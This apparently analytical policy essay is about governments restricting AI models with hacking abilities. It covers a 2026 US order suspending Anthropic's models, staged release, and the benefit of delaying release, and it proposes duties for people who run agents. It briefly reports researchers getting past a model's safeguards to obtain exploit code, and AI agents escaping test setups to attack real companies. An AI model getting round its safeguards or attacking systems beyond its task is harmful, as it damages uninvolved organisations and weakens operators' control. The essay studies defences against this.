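On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of vetted defenders. Three days later, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either version. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

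The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around the model's safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials gave no details of their concern in the letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later found that every other model it tried could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the order did not cover. If so, the order kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, and it describes testing only the technique in Amazon's report.

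*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also stops harmless coding requests more often, and these then go to the weaker Opus 4.8.

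The order's legal basis was doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had told companies for years that using software remotely is not an export, and a bill in Congress would give the department the power it had just used. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed a much milder executive order on AI and security. It asked agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model, and it expressly disclaimed any power to require licences (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, 2026). The Treasury and two security agencies were to set a threshold of hacking ability through a classified process (McDermott, *New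 executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, 2026). The White House finished the framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so start-ups can't plan for the threshold. In October, Conner called the result a de facto licensing system (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026), and it was still unclear which models it covered.

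### Access that defenders keep

Staged release avoids the worst effect of the June order, which was to take the model away from defenders as well. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners, they had 143 days before anyone could download a comparable model. Staged release delays criminals who depend on open-weight models, but not those who steal an approved user's account. It also disadvantages organisations that the developer doesn't invite.

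Limits on access also shut out some defenders, and programmes for verified defenders reduce this problem by letting more people apply. These programmes work best for registered companies that have a security team and time to fill in forms before an emergency. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may have no company, security team or spare time, and may live in a country the AI developer doesn't serve. AI developers could partly fix this by approving software projects and hospitals without waiting for them to apply.

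Account monitoring can stop an attacker after an attack has begun, but only on a hosted model. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, and it admits that this is a real disadvantage with customers. Monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose 100,000 honest security workers and 100 attackers use a service, and its monitor flags 90% of the attackers and 1% of the honest workers. Automatically banning everyone flagged would remove 90 attackers and 1,000 honest workers, or about 11 honest workers for every attacker. These numbers are invented, but attackers are presumably rare among customers, so somebody has to review the flags before banning anyone.

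A better way to rank bypasses might have prevented the June shutdown. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores how much a bypass adds beyond what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if weaker models could do the same work. No government has agreed to follow the scale.

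Some limits also apply to defenders. According to Martin, Anthropic announced on 8 December that no customer, however well vetted, could use Claude to help break encryption. That may be reasonable for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, but it also stops researchers from using Claude to test encryption in order to strengthen it.

### Before the weights are public

Testing is most valuable before a developer publishes a model's weights, because publication can't be reversed. The tests have to include modified versions of the model, because attackers will modify it. OpenAI tested modified versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. It released them even though, according to Zhang, it had concluded that doing so could add new biological capabilities. Testing can delay a model's spread only if the results can stop its release. Zhang points out that governments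 recognise withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to do it.

Tests can also show that a model is dangerous more reliably than they can show that it isn't. Kimi K3 did poorly at building browser exploits, but that gave little assurance about GLM-5.3, so each release needs its own tests.

Safeguards built into a model's weights delay misuse for even less time, because a skilled team can remove them and publish the modified model. Filtering hacking material out of the training data may work for longer, but it is also more likely to hurt defenders, because it would make the model worse at repairing code.

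Developers can also sell access to a model for some months before publishing its weights. Moonshot did this for about a month with Kimi K3.1 Pro. During the delay, the developer can watch for misuse and ban accounts, while defenders use the model to look for flaws. A six-month delay would keep most of the benefits of open release but postpone them. It would also cost Chinese developers sales. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites an interview in which Li Zixuan of Z.ai said that Americans "just don't accept your API" when a company is Chinese, so it has to be open to enter that market.

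The United States cannot order a company in Beijing to delay releasing a model, and Cheung and Wang find that it has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A January 2025 rule covered only closed models' weights, and the Trump administration rescinded it before it took effect. US officials have since considered blacklisting Chinese laboratories and making American companies that host Chinese models responsible for security incidents. Neither measure had become policy by July (凤凰网科技, *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型*, 2026), and *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no blacklisting by mid-October.

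Such measures would mostly restrict honest American businesses. A criminal who has downloaded the weights doesn't need an American company to host the model, though one who rents a model by the token might have to find another supplier.

### What defenders must finish in six months

Delaying attackers' access to a new model reduces harm only to the extent that defenders remove weaknesses before the delay ends. Suppose a restriction keeps the model from attackers for six months, while defenders use it from the start. If defenders fix nothing in that time, the attacks begin six months later.

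Let r be the share of the remaining exposure that defenders remove each month, where exposure counts each weakness by the damage an attacker could do with it. If the attackers' monthly harm is proportional to the exposure that remains, a delay of D months avoids this share of the total harm:

**share avoided = 1 − (1 − r)^D**

| Exposure removed each month | 1-month delay | 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|
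| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 2% | 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 47% |
| 20% | 20% | 74% |

The benefit of delaying the spread of AI hacking agents depends on how quickly defenders repair their systems during the delay. Defenders who wait until the attacks begin gain nothing from the extra months, however hard they work afterward.

Restricting a model can also do harm by keeping it from defenders. As an invented example, suppose the model would cause $100 million of harm if released without delay. If defenders remove 10% of the remaining exposure each month, a six-month delay would prevent about $47 million of that harm. If the restriction also shuts out most defenders, so that they remove only 2% a month until it ends, the delay would prevent about $11 million. If losing the model also costs defenders $3 million a month in slower work and undetected intruders, the restriction would cost them $18 million,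 more than it saves. To break even, defenders would have to remove at least 18% of the initial exposure over the six months, or about 3.3% a month. This calculation ignores new flaws that developers add in the meantime.

The calendar is tighter than six months suggests. Assume that people need 28 days to check and report a flaw, its maker needs 14 days to fix it and slow customers need 90 days to install the fix:

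| Day | Work that defenders must have finished |
|---|---|
| 48 | Finding the last flaw they can fix in time |
| 76 | Checking it and reporting it to the maker |
| 90 | Releasing the fix |
| 180 | Installing it |

Flaws that defenders find after day 48 will still be open at slow customers when attackers get the model. If customers installed fixes within 30 days, flaws found as late as day 108 could be fixed in time. That would gain as much time as restricting the model for two more months, without needing any foreign government's agreement. Volunteer projects that take 90 days to write a fix would be too late even for flaws found on the first day, unless somebody paid for help or their users installed the fixes faster.

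Much of the defensive work does not need a new model. On the first day of a delay, owners could start fixing the exposed control panels, weak passwords and old flaws behind most of the autumn's attacks, and replacing routers that no longer get updates. A government that imposes a delay should publish how much of this work is complete after three months. If little has changed, it should spend money on installation before asking for a longer delay.

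### When several developers reach the same level

Restricting a single company largely fails once several developers can build the same model. Restricting more of them can delay publication until the earliest unrestricted developer is ready. Suppose four developers could publish equally capable models, the first now and the others in one, two and six months. Restricting only the first delays publication by one month, restricting the first two delays it by two months, and restricting the first three delays it by six.

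Delaying a release by even one month has some value, because the fixes customers install in that month keep working afterwards. At a repair rate of 10% a month, the delay would avoid 10% of the harm. A government has to weigh this benefit against the cost to the one company it holds back, which can lose customers to competitors.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares open-weight models to strong encryption, whose export the United States restricted in the 1990s. Researchers published the methods, programmers copied the software, and the government had largely given up by 2000. This is a good argument against trying to permanently prevent hacking ability from spreading, but a weaker one against trying to delay it by six months, since a delay can succeed even if everybody has the model afterwards.

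Open-weight models already lag behind closed ones, so governments can start repairs when the best closed model reaches a new level, even if no one imposes a delay. AISI says this gap "gives advance notice" of what will become available to anyone, Martin reports. But restricting the closed model may not lengthen the gap much. Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the public, and GLM-5.3 still approached its abilities within about five months.

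Only China could order the developers of the leading open-weight models of 2026 to delay release. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by the scholar Chen Bing that would let companies publish basic models after registering them, require security reviews and export controls for frontier models, and keep the most sensitive models largely closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid publication if someone could use a model's parameters to find vulnerabilities. Neither proposal is law, but in July Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on their most advanced models.

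Beijing has strong reasons not to restrict open models. They help Chinese chipmakers, attract foreign developers and let Chinese agencies work without a foreign supplier. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping called in July for the country to "encourage open source and openness". Woodward and Rogoyski note that Beijing's position could change if attackers used Chinese models against Chinese interests.

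Limits on chips are meant to delay the next model. In November, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says this should stop buyers from using foreign data centres to get around existing controls. The rule is too new to judge. Earlier chip controls did not keep open-weight models more than a few months behind at hacking, although DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Chip limits also don't affect model weights that criminals already have.

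### Countries and small firms without access

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American-owned buyers. A Brazilian hosting company that wants to run defensive agents for local banks may therefore face more paperwork than an American-owned competitor in the same city.

Much of the harm from the June order also fell on foreign customers. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning or any contractual remedy. The French president said European governments couldn't build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Meanwhile, attackers in any country could keep using open-weight models or stolen accounts. Such an order can therefore deprive a country of the strongest defensive tool without protecting it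 from attack.

Countries that Washington can cut off from closed models have an incentive to build or keep models that nobody can take away. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation, where Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems partly because Washington could deny them GPS. Most countries can't train a frontier model, but Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a government could run downloaded models on its own machines for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Those models would be good enough to sort logs and review code. As Washington restricts closed models more often, open-weight models become more valuable to its allies, and a later agreement to limit open release becomes harder to reach.

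Small American firms have a similar complaint about limits on Chinese models, which are often the cheapest they can get. In July, the Little Tech Association wrote to officials on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. It asked for safeguards based on a model's abilities, its users and how they deploy it, rather than on whether its developer has published the weights. It also wanted the government to treat a Chinese-run service differently from Chinese weights on an American machine. This distinction makes sense for the risks of stolen data and foreign control, but it doesn't help with misuse, since a criminal can also run the weights on an American machine.

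### Duties for people who run agents

Most of these rules concern the companies that make models or chips. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators pay too little attention to deployment, where OpenAI's July accident happened. They add that any organisation can learn to contain an agent without owning a frontier model.

| | Binding | Voluntary, draft or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Computer crime law, chip export controls, some state laws on frontier models | Federal testing before release, liability for hosts of Chinese models |
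| United Kingdom | Computer crime law | AISI's model tests, NCSC guidance on agents |
| European Union | AI Act duties on developers to evaluate the most powerful models and report serious incidents | NCSC-style guidance for operators would fill a gap |
| China | Security assessment and registration of some public AI services | Tiers for open release, security guide for agents, risk grades for applications |

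The American state laws mainly require disclosure. Zhang reports that California makes frontier developers publish how they manage risk, and Pillsbury (2026) reports that New York has also passed laws on frontier models. A draft federal law would temporarily override some state AI laws. The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring developers to test the most powerful general-purpose models by attacking them, even if the weights are open. The European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw such a model, but that would not remove copies people have already downloaded.

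China's existing rule covers public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people, according to China Policy's *Institutionalising open source*, so it is not aimed at people who run agents privately. China's standards body has drafted a guide to using OpenClaw and similar open-source agents securely (MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent*). A separate draft would grade AI applications on five levels, partly by how autonomously they act (China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*). These drafts come closest to regulating how people operate agents, though a guide does not create a legal duty.

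A useful duty would depend on the task, not the size of the company. It could require anyone who gives an agent a hacking task to block its access to every system outside the test, remove working passwords for other systems, keep logs where the agent can't change them, and name a person who can stop the run. A dental practice whose agent answers email would have to do much less. A small testing firm would mostly need staff time to comply, and it would keep its access to the model.

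The effect of such a rule would depend on who complies. Suppose careless testing firms attack a real system by accident in one run in 60, and careful firms in one in 10,000. If 80% of the careless firms start to comply, accidents fall by about 80%, and the firms that still ignore the rule cause nearly all the rest. Inspectors should therefore look for those firms instead of asking careful ones for more reports. Criminals would ignore the rule, as they ignored CyberStrikeAI's terms of use before its owner withdrew it.

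Contracts can bind outside testers sooner than a new law can. Penetration testers already agree with clients on which systems they may attack. Anthropic's accidents began with a misunderstanding between the company and its supplier about an internet connection, so contracts should specify who cuts the connection and who checks it before each run. Test builders should also give fictional targets domain names that nobody can register. This would have been an easy precaution when Claude attacked a real company that shared its name with the target.

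Criminal law helps mainly against deliberate attacks. The June executive order directed prosecutors to give priority to people who use AI to break into computers (Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026)). But the basic offence of unauthorised access in American and British law requires intent or knowledge, so an operator whose agent escapes by accident has probably not committed it. The victim could sue for negligence if it knows whose agent broke in, but two of the organisations that Claude entered noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

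Clearer civil liability would give firms with assets, and their insurers, a reason to pay for isolation. It would have little effect on a hobbyist who can't pay for the damage. It could also discourage reporting, because an operator who finds an accident in its logs might prefer not to tell a victim who hasn't noticed. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by requiring operators to tell the victim within days, and by setting lower penalties for those who do and much higher ones for those who hide the accident. Operators who report would still have to pay for the victim's repairs.
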